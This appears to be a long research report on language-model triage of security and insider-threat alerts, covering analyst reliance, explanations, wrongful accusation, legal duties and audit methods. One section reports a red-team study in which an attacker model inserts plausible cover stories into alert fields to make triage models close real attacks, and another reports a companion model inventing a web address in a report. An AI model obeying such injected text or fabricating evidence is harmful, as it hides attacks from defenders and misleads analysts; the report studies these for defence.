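*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Al Faisal and colleagues, 2026) followed a model through live work rather than a trial, where analysts know that somebody is scoring them. Two of the researchers worked as analysts in the security operations centre of a large university for about 14 months and built an AI "companion" around the team's routine. It reads a ticket, searches the logs, looks up addresses in outside reputation services, identifies the device and its owner, and drafts a report with a verdict and a recommendation. It has read-only access. For most of the study it ran on GLM-4.7-Flash, a model small enough to run on the centre's own hardware.

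In the study by Banstola and colleagues, six analysts other than the researchers used the model on 108 tickets over roughly the last three months of the data, and three of them handled 100 of these. The analysts chose which tickets to give the model, so the sample may lean towards those it handles well. The tickets were network alerts, not insider cases.

The analysts reused at least part of the draft's text on 91% of tickets but kept its verdict on only 67%. The full breakdown can be calculated from the published counts.

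| Companion's draft verdict | Analyst: benign | Analyst: uncertain | Analyst: malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

All seven outright disagreements were tickets that the companion labelled malicious and the analyst closed as benign. Banstola and colleagues judge one of them a clear mistake by the companion. The alert included a link to background reading on a known password-stealing program, and the companion reported the program as if it were on the computer. They regard the other six as judgement calls. Five were about how much a clean reputation for the outside address should count against a detection rule for malicious traffic, and in four of those the firewall had already blocked the traffic.

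Analysts objected to none of the 38 drafts that judged a ticket benign. Those drafts may all have been correct, but nobody reinvestigated the tickets independently, so the agreement cannot show whether the companion missed an attack. Banstola and colleagues think their observations ease the worry that analysts trust AI too much. The observations support that view better for accusations, since analysts overruled or softened 8 of 30, than for benign verdicts.

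Much of the analysts' contribution was local knowledge. Of the 26 uncertain drafts they closed as benign, 15 concerned the same harmless-looking pattern, a service that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. Students at the university routinely set these up, but the companion had no tool for finding that out. On 12 tickets, analysts filled in the device, the user or the content of the traffic by hand after the companion's searches found nothing. They also deleted its stated doubts from 26 reports they closed as benign, so later readers would not learn that the model had been unsure.

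In one report, the companion invented a suspicious web address that fit the pattern described in the alert but appeared neither in the alert nor in any search result. The analyst found out only by asking where the address came from. Analysts sent follow-up messages on only 17 of the 108 tickets.

Analysts used the companion on three tickets in the four weeks before the researchers added screenshots of the pages behind its lookups, and on 105 afterwards. The model cannot invent a screenshot, and an analyst can use one to confirm a fact quickly. Screenshots don't help with wrong inferences, though. The companion did look up the password-stealing program, so a screenshot of that lookup would have shown real information about the program, even though nobody had found it on the computer.

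Towards the end, one analyst told the researchers, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." The three main users estimated time savings of around 30 to 50%, which is a good reason to rely on it. But habitual use can lead people to check less. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations, who rated over-reliance as the greatest risk in almost every interview. One manager described how people skip a review once because the model has been right so far, then keep skipping it until the model is making decisions without anyone noticing. These are perceptions, some about the future, but a few interviewees admitted that they already don't always check a model's output.

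### Explanations that help and explanations that persuade

A model's explanation often makes its verdict more convincing, even when the verdict is wrong. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which explanations made people accept both right and wrong advice more often, while sources helped them reject wrong answers from language models. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five studies with 731 people, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone.

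That condition is hard to meet in Joan's case. An analyst can check in a minute that she copied 1,400 files late at night, but checking whether she was stealing them requires asking her manager, however good the explanation is.

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four types of explanation for a recommendation. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students judged four simulated alerts with each type. One type, the counterfactual, shows what would change the recommendation, for example that the alert would drop in priority if the address were not on a threat list. Another, the hybrid, shows a confidence bar and lets the user open a written rationale.

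| | Confidence bar | Written rationale | Counterfactual | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Seconds per alert | 18.4 | 16.7 | 21.2 | 19.1 |
| Trust score (0–100) | 54 | 63 | 71 | 78 |
| Changed their first judgement | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

Counterfactuals and the hybrid seem to have made people think harder. Written rationales were the quickest to use, but novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. That is a concern because most language-model products offer a short, fluent rationale. However, Rajhans does not separate alerts where the recommendation was right from those where it was wrong, so higher accuracy could mean that people followed good advice more often. The "trust calibration" score comes from a questionnaire about how much people trust the system, so it doesn't measure whether they trust it at the right times.

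Withholding the verdict looks promising. Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBuddy*, built an assistant that selects the most relevant facts about an alert and shows the evidence for and against each possible answer, without recommending one. Thirteen people, only one of whom had used intrusion-detection software before, got 45 of 52 decisions right with the selection and 34 of 52 with all the facts. They were also faster with the selection, and their reported trust did not rise. The gain was largest on harmless alerts that the underlying software tended to mistake for attacks. Nobody judged these correctly with all the facts, but 7 of 13 did with the selection. When participants could switch between the two views, they again got 34 of 52 right, though this condition always came last and they may have been tired.

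The way a model presents its verdict can change how much analysts rely on it, even when the evidence is the same. In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, a study set in a simulated security centre, Malamas and Koutras (2026) found that people accepted assertive recommendations more readily than hedged ones, and began accepting verdicts automatically sooner after a run of high-confidence ones. They also report that people who saw an early error stayed suspicious even after the system improved. That result is puzzling because they state that every participant saw the same alerts in the same order. They don't give the number of participants either, so these findings are best treated as leads to check.

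A confidence score raises a further problem, because people may read "30% likely to be malicious" as "probably fine". Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, propose telling the analyst where the threshold for action lies:

threshold = cost of a false escalation / (cost of a false escalation + cost of a miss)

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false escalation, the analyst should escalate any alert with more than a 9% probability of being a real threat. In one study's simulation, this greatly reduced the harm from errors compared with escalating only above 70%, but no human took part. The study also has a safety rule that escalates uncertain alerts, those with a probability of 45 to 55%, even if they fall below the threshold. The rule has no effect at a 9% threshold because those alerts are already above it.

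Explanations based on a model's internal features deserve particular caution. To test whether certain features matter to a flag, an auditor removes them and compares the result with a control, an edit of similar size that leaves them in place. Angdembay found that the outcome depends heavily on how the auditor measures size. In 33 of 34 runs on seven language models, shifting that measure by at most 18% of the distance between two standard choices was predicted to eliminate the difference between the removal and the control. When Angdembay made the shift, at least 58% of the difference disappeared, or it reversed. An analyst shown such features as the reason for a flag on Joan could not tell how much the evidence for them depended on the auditor's choice of measure.

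Analysts' preferences are a poor guide to what works. *Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025), which drew on interviews and a survey of 248 security staff, found that staff were willing to accept less accurate output if the explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) cites a deployed explanation tool that analysts seldom used and that did not make them more accurate. Rastogi and colleagues also heard requests for more organisational context, which are better supported because missing context caused many of the companion's uncertain verdicts.

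### When the alert names a colleague

No one appears to have tested how analysts respond to wrong verdicts planted among insider alerts. Three features of the analysts' work could change the results.

The alert concerns a person, and the evidence on judging people with an AI's help is not encouraging. *AI Watchdog* notes that making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's usually reduces automation bias, but that three interventions of this general kind failed with 373 participants judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In a study of parole decisions, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), participants agreed with the AI 59% of the time without explanations of its fairness and 57% with them, a difference that could be chance. Neither task is security work, and an investigator who knows Joan could also read the same verdict more kindly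 or more harshly.

Analysts might instead trust an insider-threat model too little. *Developing Visualisations to Enhance an Insider Threat Product* (2021) describes analysts who were wary of AI-generated alerts, and suggests showing each AI alert beside the nearest alert from a rule the analysts had written. The paper predates language models that can generate fluent justifications for their verdicts, so analysts may no longer be as wary.

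Feedback on closures is also slow, and often never comes. Suppose a model closes 1,000 insider alerts in a year, 10 of which were real thefts, and only one of those thefts is discovered. The closures will look 99.9% correct to analysts, when the true figure is 99%, so they will have little reason to start checking them. Because false escalations are discovered much sooner, analysts could learn to doubt the model's escalations while growing more confident in its closures, where the larger problem lay in the phishing trial.

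Analysts are also under pressure not to miss a case. Most of the practitioners in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* wanted models to lean towards false positives and leave the final check to people. With network alerts, false positives mainly create extra work, as when one interviewee's model kept flagging nightly backups as data theft. If a model wrongly flags an employee such as Joan, it can also damage her reputation. Yet an analyst who clears her takes personal responsibility for a possible theft, while one who agrees with the model can point to its verdict. Analysts may therefore confirm wrong accusations more often than they did in Microsoft's trial, where they lost only one point for calling a harmless email malicious.

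## What a wrong flag means for the employee, and what the law requires

If an analyst confirms a wrong flag on Joan, the investigation will probably start without her knowledge, because warning a real thief would give them time to delete evidence. An investigator may read her emails and chat messages, including ones about her health or her children. The company may suspend her access, in which case she can't finish the handover and her colleagues will see that something is wrong. The company may then interview her and dismiss her. Joan has already resigned, so a bad reference or a lawyer's letter to her new employer might hurt her more than dismissal.

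With a system such as RedChronos, an employee can be locked out before a human sees the case. Interviewers can also mistakenly treat a victim, like Chris in OrgForge-IT, as a suspect.

An investigation can count against Joan even after she is cleared. If the investigator closes her case with "no evidence found", the next analyst to get an alert about her will see the earlier investigation and may suspect a pattern. But both alerts could come from her habit of working after her children are asleep, in which case the second adds little evidence to the first.

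### Accused on a computer's evidence

The best-documented wrongful accusations of this kind come from the British Post Office. From 1999, it ran its branch accounts on Horizon, a system built by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office held the sub-postmaster who ran the branch responsible. By 2015, it had prosecuted roughly 700 sub-postmasters for offences such as theft and false accounting. One of them, Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, went to prison in 2010 while pregnant.

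In 2019, the High Court found in *Bates v Post Office* that faults in Horizon could create such shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's, in a single judgment in 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more in 2024.

An employee wrongly flagged by a triage model faces a similar difficulty to the sub-postmasters in mounting a defence. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of the records that could have provided it. An employer likewise holds the logs, the prompt and the model's output. The cases differ in that Horizon was accounting software with no language model, and most sub-postmasters were self-employed, though they were insiders in the sense that they had legitimate access to the system.

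Joan's position is in one respect harder than that of the sub-postmasters, who could eventually show that Horizon's figures were unreliable. The logs about Joan are accurate, so she has to show why she copied the files.

There appears to be no public record of a language model's triage verdict leading to the dismissal of an innocent employee. That is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because employees may never learn that a model was involved, and settlements are often confidential.

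### OpenAI's search for leakers

An insider alert identifies an employee who may have done nothing wrong, whereas after a leak to the press the company knows what happened and has to find out who did it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, OpenAI's security team looks for leakers by feeding news articles about the company's internal affairs into a version of ChatGPT that can read internal documents and employees' Slack messages and emails. The model looks for files or channels that contain the published information, shows who had access to them, and suggests possible sources.

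The Information first reported this account, citing one unnamed person familiar with the matter. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way, and nobody outside the company seems to know how this version is special. The Decoder says an internal data-analysis agent that OpenAI engineers had recently presented could serve the purpose, but does not confirm that it does. There is no public figure for how often the suggested sources are innocent.

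According to the summary in Palazzolo's *Source*, the tool cross-references articles with access logs. A log of who opened a memo is much better evidence than a list of who was allowed to open it, but it is still weak evidence against any one person. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, 300 of them opened the memo, and one of those 300 leaked it. The log raises each reader's chance of being the leaker from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 300, but 299 of the 300 are innocent.

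A second leak narrows the list if the same person was behind both. If the second memo also had 300 readers, and people opened the memos at random, only about 18 of the first memo's 299 innocent readers would have opened both. But people on the same project read the same documents. If half of the first memo's readers also opened the second, about 150 innocent people remain on the list.

The leaker may not be on the list. They might have heard the news in a meeting or seen it on a colleague's screen. A reporter may also have combined several sources, in which case the document closest to the article may not be the one that leaked. Investigators therefore need evidence that distinguishes the leaker from the other readers, such as a message to the reporter or wording that appeared in only one person's copy. To find it, they may have to search the messages of hundreds of innocent people, and those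 who talk to journalists as part of their job will look the most suspicious.

OpenAI has good reasons to want secrecy, since it holds customers' data and unreleased models and a hacker has already broken into its internal messaging system. Digital Trends' *OpenAI messaging system hacked* reports that Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an employee, had warned in a memo that foreign intelligence services could get into the company's systems. OpenAI later dismissed him, and a spokesperson said the dismissal was unrelated to the memo. Whatever the reason, a colleague with a similar concern might hesitate to write it down if the security team can use a model to search every message.

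A list of who read a document also looks the same whether the leaker sold a trade secret or exposed a danger to the public, though the law partly distinguishes the two. The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report certain breaches of EU law. It also protects public disclosures under some conditions, such as when the authorities have failed to act. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects confidential disclosures to officials or a lawyer made to report a suspected violation of law, but not a leak to a newspaper.

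Monitoring may deter employees from speaking up, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Trent (2026), in *Insider Risk Programs Are Mostly About Monitoring, Not Culture*, argues that employees who feel watched report fewer suspicious requests and process failures, and that some work around the controls. This is plausible, and would mean that monitoring creates some of the risk it is meant to reduce, but Trent offers no data.

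### Who gets flagged more often

A low average false-positive rate can hide a high one for a small group. Suppose that 500 of the hypothetical company's 10,000 employees work nights, and that the detector treats late activity as a warning sign. If it flags 10% of innocent night workers and 0.53% of other innocent employees, the overall false-positive rate is still 1%. The table assumes that insiders are equally common in both groups and that the detector catches 90% of them.

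| | Night workers | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 500 | 9,500 |
| Insiders, on average | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| Innocent employees flagged | about 50 | about 50 |
| Chance that a flagged employee is an insider | about 1% | about 15% |

Night workers are 5% of the staff but half of the innocent people flagged. An analyst who treats every flag as equally strong evidence will be far too suspicious of night workers.

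These error rates are invented, because nobody appears to have published a triage model's false-escalation rate broken down by employees' shift, caring duties, disability or first language. The nearest measurements are Angdembay's test with swapped employee profiles and Google's finding that the same people kept ranking high, but neither compares these groups.

The clearest measured gap concerns non-native writers, and it comes from a different task, detecting AI-written text. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) tested seven detectors on essays by people who had learned English as a foreign language. On average, the detectors wrongly labelled 61% of these essays as AI-written, but they made few such mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. They treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language tend to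 use a smaller vocabulary. A triage model that reads chat messages for signs of resentment might similarly mistake blunt phrasing for hostility, but that is a guess.

There is reason to expect wrong flags for other groups too, but nobody has measured how often they happen. Carers often work at odd hours, as Joan did. Someone back from six months' leave has no recent activity to compare with, so a normal first week of catching up can look like a sudden burst of downloads. People in unusual roles, such as a company's only archivist, have no colleagues in similar jobs whose behaviour would make theirs look ordinary. Comparing night workers with other night workers would help carers, but not the archivist.

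### Data protection in the EU

In its current form, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally bans decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The ban has exceptions, such as contractual necessity or explicit consent, as AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, explains. Under those two exceptions, the person can still request human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

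An employer could argue that triage falls outside this rule, because escalation only opens an inquiry and a human makes any decision that follows. This argument is strongest when investigators often disagree with the model. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A triage verdict that investigators nearly always follow looks similar, although *SCHUFA* concerned a score passed from one company to another.

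Having a person sign off on a decision is not enough either. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on drivers whose accounts Uber had closed after its software signalled fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found the human role too slight to take the decisions outside the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions. An employer would have to show that its reviewers change outcomes. It is far from certain that they do, since many analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial let a planted false accusation stand.

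The European Commission has proposed changing this part of the GDPR to make automated decisions easier. By March 2026, a draft compromise among the member states had dropped that change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

Where the rule applies, the employer must also tell people that it makes automated decisions and give them meaningful information about the logic involved. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice said this means explaining, in a form people can understand, the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A language model's written rationale may not meet this requirement, because it can read well without reflecting how the model produced its result.

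Other duties apply whoever makes the decision. An employer needs a lawful basis for monitoring, must collect no more than is necessary, and must normally assess the risks to staff before starting systematic monitoring. The European Court of Human Rights set out the main tests in *Bărbulescu v Romania* (2017), a case about a man whose employer read his messages and dismissed him. Courts should ask whether the employer gave notice beforehand, how far the monitoring went, whether it had a legitimate reason, and whether a less intrusive method would have worked.

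Employers can sometimes monitor staff without notice. In *López Ribalda v Spain* (2019), the same court accepted hidden cameras in a supermarket because the manager had a reasonable suspicion of serious theft. An alert alone probably wouldn't create enough suspicion to justify secretly reading Joan's messages if, as in the hypothetical company, only 8% of flagged employees are insiders. Asking her manager first would be less intrusive and probably more informative.

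### Does the EU AI Act cover insider-risk scoring?

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties until 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. They were postponed partly because technical standards were late.

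Whether insider-risk tools will fall under them is disputed, and the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) support both answers. The draft says that "behaviour" may include how far people keep, or might keep, to workplace rules, and gives "employee risk profiling" as an example, which closely describes an insider-risk score. But the next paragraph excludes systems that employers use "purely and exclusively" to protect property and company assets, which is how a vendor would describe the same product.

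Most cases probably depend on the words "purely and exclusively". A tool that warns the security team about unusual downloads has a good claim to the exclusion, but the claim weakens once the personnel department uses the output for discipline. High-risk uses also include decisions on dismissal, and the European Commission counts those that a human formally makes while relying significantly on the system's output. Long or frequent suspensions may count too, though the draft discusses these mainly for platform workers.

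The Act exempts some listed systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not systems that profile people. A vendor could argue that sorting alerts for a human is preparatory, but the exemption would still be unavailable if the tool profiles people. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) notes that this limit matters particularly for monitoring tools that rely on behavioural scoring.

Software for careless insiders can warn an employee that a file is about to go to the wrong recipient. If it tells nobody else, the European Commission would not class it as high-risk. That protection no longer applies if the software sends the warning to a manager.

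The draft is not binding. It was open for comment until 23 July 2026, with a final version due by the end of the year, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026).

BRCC's *When does AI become “high-risk”?* lists risk management, documentation, human oversight and monitoring among the obligations that apply if a triage system counts as high-risk. The Act itself requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using such a system, and a person can ask for an explanation of its role in a decision that significantly harms them. The system must also be designed so that the people overseeing it can stay aware of automation bias.

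Since February 2025, the law has banned employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions from biometric data such as a face or voice, except for medical or safety reasons. A triage model that detected anger from Joan's voice on calls would break this ban, but one that detected it from the text of her emails probably would not, because text is not biometric data.

### The United Kingdom

British law used to follow the GDPR's general ban on solely automated decisions with significant effects. On 5 February 2026, new provisions replaced the ban with a more permissive system built on safeguards, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The new provisions cover decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect and involve no meaningful human input, according to *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026) from the Information Commissioner's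 Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator.

According to Chambers' *Key provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, the strict restriction now applies only to significant decisions based entirely or partly on "special category" data. Such data include information about health and trade-union membership. For other automated decisions, the employer must tell the person, hear their side, let them contest the result, and provide human intervention on request.

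This distinction is hard to apply when a model reads employees' messages. If the model finds a note about Joan's hospital appointment and then locks her account, it is debatable whether the decision rests "partly" on health data. An employer can avoid the argument by keeping messages away from the model or having a person decide whether to lock the account.

Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* says that, in recruitment, a human must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. An analyst who reviews Joan's lockout the next morning would not meet that standard. The ICO opened a consultation on new guidance in March 2026. The draft describes the new system as "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*.

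The ICO's *What do we need to do if we use monitoring tools* covers what employers should tell workers about automated decisions and the role of human oversight. The ICO's wider guidance allows covert monitoring only in exceptional circumstances, such as suspected crime or gross misconduct, and says employers should first get senior approval and carry out a risk assessment. Whether a model's flag alone can create such a suspicion is an open question under both this guidance and European human-rights law.

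### The United States

Federal law gives Joan much less. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 restricts intercepting messages but allows it with consent, which employers usually obtain through a workplace policy. It also lets a company that runs its own email system read the messages stored there. No general federal rule requires a private employer to disclose a triage model, explain its verdict or have a human review it. In most states, an employer can dismiss someone over a mistaken suspicion, as long as the real reason is not unlawful, such as race or retaliation for protected whistleblowing.

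If a model's errors fall more heavily on one ethnic group or on disabled staff, civil-rights law may help an employee who is wrongly flagged. But the employee would need error rates by group, which employers may not have measured.

Lie detectors are an exception, because the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from using them. An employer may use a polygraph to investigate a specific loss, but it needs additional evidence before it can punish someone over the result. The National Research Council later recommended much the same principle for catching spies. The act covers polygraphs and similar devices used to judge a person's honesty, so it probably doesn't apply to a language model that reads logs.

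Executive Order 13587 of 2011 requires US federal agencies that handle classified information to run insider-threat programmes, and the accompanying standards include monitoring staff on classified networks.

State laws add some protection. New York requires employers to give new staff written notice of electronic monitoring and get their acknowledgement, and Connecticut and Delaware have similar rules. A general notice satisfies these laws, so Joan's employer might tell her that it monitors email but not that a model ranks her conduct. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell staff when they use AI in decisions on discipline or discharge, and has banned uses of AI that discriminate.

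California's privacy regulations, adopted in 2025, go further. From January 2027, covered businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, including suspension and dismissal, must give notice beforehand and explain on request how the technology produced its result. They must also offer an opt-out or, in some cases, an appeal to a human. But the rules apply only where the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't cover an employer whose reviewer understands the output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to decide differently. An investigator who phones Joan's manager before deciding would meet that test more easily than one who reads only the model's summary.

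## How to test a triage model and limit what it may decide

To judge whether a triage model treats people like Joan fairly, an employer needs to know how often the model escalates cases it should have closed and how often it closes cases it should have escalated. Vendors tend to publish a single accuracy figure, which may not distinguish between these errors.

### What "99.93% accuracy" can mean

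Rapid7, a security company, automatically closes many of its customers' low-risk alerts. Its *Helping us help you* (2025) reports that this triage is 99.93% accurate and saves more than 200 analyst hours a week. The system handles general security alerts and combines several machine-learning models that draw on the expertise of the company's analysts. Rapid7 describes the 99.93% figure in different ways. *InsightIDR AI Alert Triage Automatically Classifies Alerts with 99.93% Benign Alert Accuracy* calls it "benign alert accuracy" in the title and a "benign alert closure rate" in the text, and a press release says the system "closes benign alerts with 99.93% accuracy".

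You can read these phrases in at least three ways. The table applies each reading to a team that gets 4,484 alerts a day, 83% of them false, using survey figures that Rapid7 quotes. It treats the other 17% as real threats. The last column instead assumes that only 1 alert in 10,000 is real, the rate at the security operations centre mentioned earlier.

| Possible meaning of 99.93% | Errors a day | Score for closing everything, 17% real | Score for closing everything, 1 in 10,000 real |
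|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all verdicts that are right | about 3, of either kind | 83% | 99.99% |
| Share of harmless alerts that the system closes | about 3 false escalations, and an unknown number of missed threats | 100% | 100% |
| Share of closed alerts that are harmless | about 3 missed threats, and an unknown number of false escalations | 83% | 99.99% |

Rapid7's two articles include neither the share of alerts that were real threats nor a miss rate, so a buyer can't tell whether getting 99.93% of all verdicts right is impressive. It would be remarkable if 17% of the alerts were real, but if only 1 in 10,000 were, a program that closed every alert unread would be right 99.99% of the time.

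The number of alerts is unclear too. Rapid7 says its platform processes more than 8 trillion alerts a week, and a 0.07% error rate would mean 5.6 billion errors. But at ten minutes per alert, 200 analyst hours cover only 1,200 alerts, which at the same rate would produce less than one error a week. The 8 trillion are probably log records that nobody would have read.

*100 Wrong Verdicts a Day*, by D3 Security, another vendor of AI triage, similarly calculates that 99% accuracy on 10,000 alerts a day means 100 wrong verdicts. D3 worries most about missed attacks, but if 1 alert in 10,000 is an attack, at most one of those errors can be a missed attack and at least 99 are false escalations. With insider alerts, 99 innocent colleagues could be wrongly escalated each day.

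A vendor's summary can also leave out an important qualification. CrowdStrike presents its triage results at a setting where 98% of the alerts that the system confidently calls harmless are harmless. According to the underlying paper, *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, the system reached 98.0% on the validation alerts, which the researchers used to choose the setting, but 90.8% on test alerts from the following week. In that week, about 1 in 11 alerts it confidently called harmless would have been a real threat, instead of 1 in 50.

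The same paper shows why a buyer should ask how well a simple rule performs. An automatic search for a good prompt produced instructions with fixed numerical thresholds, such as calling an alert benign if the program was common enough. These instructions scored 87.5% on validation alerts, and the finished system, after far more training, scored 87.7%. The researchers reasonably rejected the thresholds because they were brittle and gave analysts no useful explanation. But a buyer who saw only the 87.7% might credit the model's reasoning for a score that a few thresholds could nearly match.

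### Auditing the alerts a model has closed

A company has to reopen some of the alerts a model closed to find out which ones it closed wrongly. The sample must be random, because if reviewers pick the closures that look odd, they learn nothing about the rest. Reviewers should investigate without seeing the model's verdict or rationale, since analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial missed far more malicious emails after a wrong "not malicious" verdict. Mixing in some escalated alerts keeps reviewers from guessing that the model closed every alert they see.

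Suppose a share p of closures is wrong. The chance that n random audits find no wrong closure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean audit:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives an upper limit with 95% confidence.

| Audits, none finding a wrong closure | Upper limit on wrong closures | Work at 15 minutes per audit |
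|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 25 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 75 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 250 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 750 hours |

Showing that fewer than 1 in 1,000 closures are wrong therefore takes about 3,000 audits with no wrong closures found. The insider team of three analysts would need 42 working days to do them, with no time for new alerts. Finding a single wrong closure among the 3,000 raises the upper limit on the error rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, or 1 in 640. If reviewers recognise only 83% of real threats, as analysts without AI did in Microsoft's trial, the limit is 3.6/n even when they find no wrong closures.

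This limit applies to the share of closures that are wrong, not to the miss rate, which is the share of real cases that the model closes. If 1 alert in 10,000 is an attack, a program that closes every alert is wrong in only 1 closure in 10,000 and would easily pass an audit with a limit of 1 in 1,000. To show that a model closes fewer than a tenth of attacks at that attack rate, auditors would have to rule out an error rate of 1 in 100,000 closures, which takes about 300,000 audited closures with no errors.

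Audits are far more practical when a detector has already shortened the queue. In the hypothetical company of 10,000, the second stage closed about 93 alerts, including three on real insiders. A random sample of 30 would include at least one of those three 69% of the time. Reviewing all 93 would take one analyst about four days, if 15 minutes were enough for each.

For insider alerts, though, 15 minutes is often not enough. A reviewer who reopens Joan's alert finds the same midnight download and still can't tell whether her manager asked for it. Auditors therefore need a category for alerts they can't resolve from the logs, and the company should report how many there are instead of counting them as correct closures. Each audit also subjects an employee who is almost certainly innocent to further scrutiny. Using pseudonyms reduces that harm, and so does reviewing the alert's own evidence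 before opening messages or files.

### Planted cases and silent running

Planting test cases measures the miss rate directly, even when real cases are rare. If volunteers stage 60 thefts and the model escalates every one, the rule of three puts its miss rate for similar thefts below 5%, without 300,000 audits. Google's volunteers did something similar for Facade.

Planted thefts may not show how well the model catches real ones, because testers plant what they can think of and real thieves may behave differently. Staged activity can also be recognizable as staged, for example from a new account or an oddly neat sequence of events. To measure false escalations, the company also needs innocent cases, such as a real handover that a manager approved in person.

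Some staged cases should include text that an attacker has written to mislead the triage model. Canale had a language model play an attacker who adds text to fields that attackers control, such as a command line or the written justification for emergency access. After each attempt, the attacker received only the triage model's verdict and then tried again. Gemini 3.1 flash-lite closed 19 of 46 attacks with no added text, and the attacker got it to close 56% of the other 27 within eight attempts. Gemini 4 closed 4 of 28 with no added text, and the attacker got it to close 17% of the other 24 within four attempts.

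Direct instructions to the model, such as telling it to classify the alert as benign, hardly ever worked. The texts that worked were plausible cover stories, such as a maintenance ticket number. This complicates insider triage because the ticket that reads "archive for successor" is also the best evidence in Joan's favour. The model shouldn't ignore the ticket, but the software around the model can check whether it exists, who opened it and whether they opened it before the download. A test should include both real and invented tickets.

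A buyer can also test how a product handles missing evidence. D3 suggests making a data source unreachable during a live demonstration to see whether the product still delivers a verdict. It also recommends that the surrounding software record "checked, not found" separately from "not checked", and block closure if any required search failed. That would help with failed searches, but not with cases like the one in ALERT-BENCH where GPT-4.1 searched successfully for the wrong thing. AIDA's stricter evidence for closing is useful there.

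Before letting a model decide anything, a company can run it silently on live alerts. Analysts work as usual without seeing the model's output, and someone compares that output with the analysts' decisions. This is a good way to measure false escalations because the insider team's 80 alerts a day add up to 4,800 in 60 working days, nearly all of them innocent.

Silent running provides much less evidence about misses. If the company has one real case a month and the model catches all three in a quarter, its true miss rate could still be as high as 63%. Silent running also can't reveal a real case that both the model and the analysts close, and it doesn't show how analysts will behave once they can see the model's verdicts.

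### When a confidence score can decide

Many products let a model close an alert only if it is confident enough. This is sensible if the model's confidence is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the model is right. Of 100 alerts that the model labels harmless with 90% confidence, about 90 should be harmless.

The confidence score a model writes in its answer may be unrelated to whether the answer is correct. Canale's fine-tuned Qwen models, for example, had learned to state 0.9 every time. A rule that closes alerts at 0.9 or above would accept all of their "benign" verdicts, and raising the threshold to 0.91 would exclude them all.

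An alternative is the probability that the model internally assigns to the word "benign" or "malicious". Canale suggests calibrating that probability on alerts kept out of training, but did not test this. It may fail for models that write out their reasoning before giving a label. In *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, the model had usually stated its conclusion by the end of its reasoning, so it assigned the final label a probability close to 1 whether the conclusion was right or wrong.

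CrowdStrike's researchers therefore trained a second copy of the model as a calibrator. They had the triage model answer each training alert four times and marked each answer right or wrong. The calibrator read the alert, the reasoning and the verdict, and learned to predict whether the verdict was correct. An untrained copy was useless as a calibrator because its confidence stayed around 0.73 and never reached the level needed to close alerts.

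The trained calibrator also produced the fall from 98.0% to 90.8%. A simpler model that gave just a label dropped less, from 98.9% to 98.3%, but it could confidently close only about a third as many harmless alerts. A company that relies on a calibrator should keep checking it against fresh audits. It should also check groups such as night workers separately, because a score that is right on average may overstate the risk for one group and understate it for another.

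### Repeat runs, updates and unfamiliar attacks

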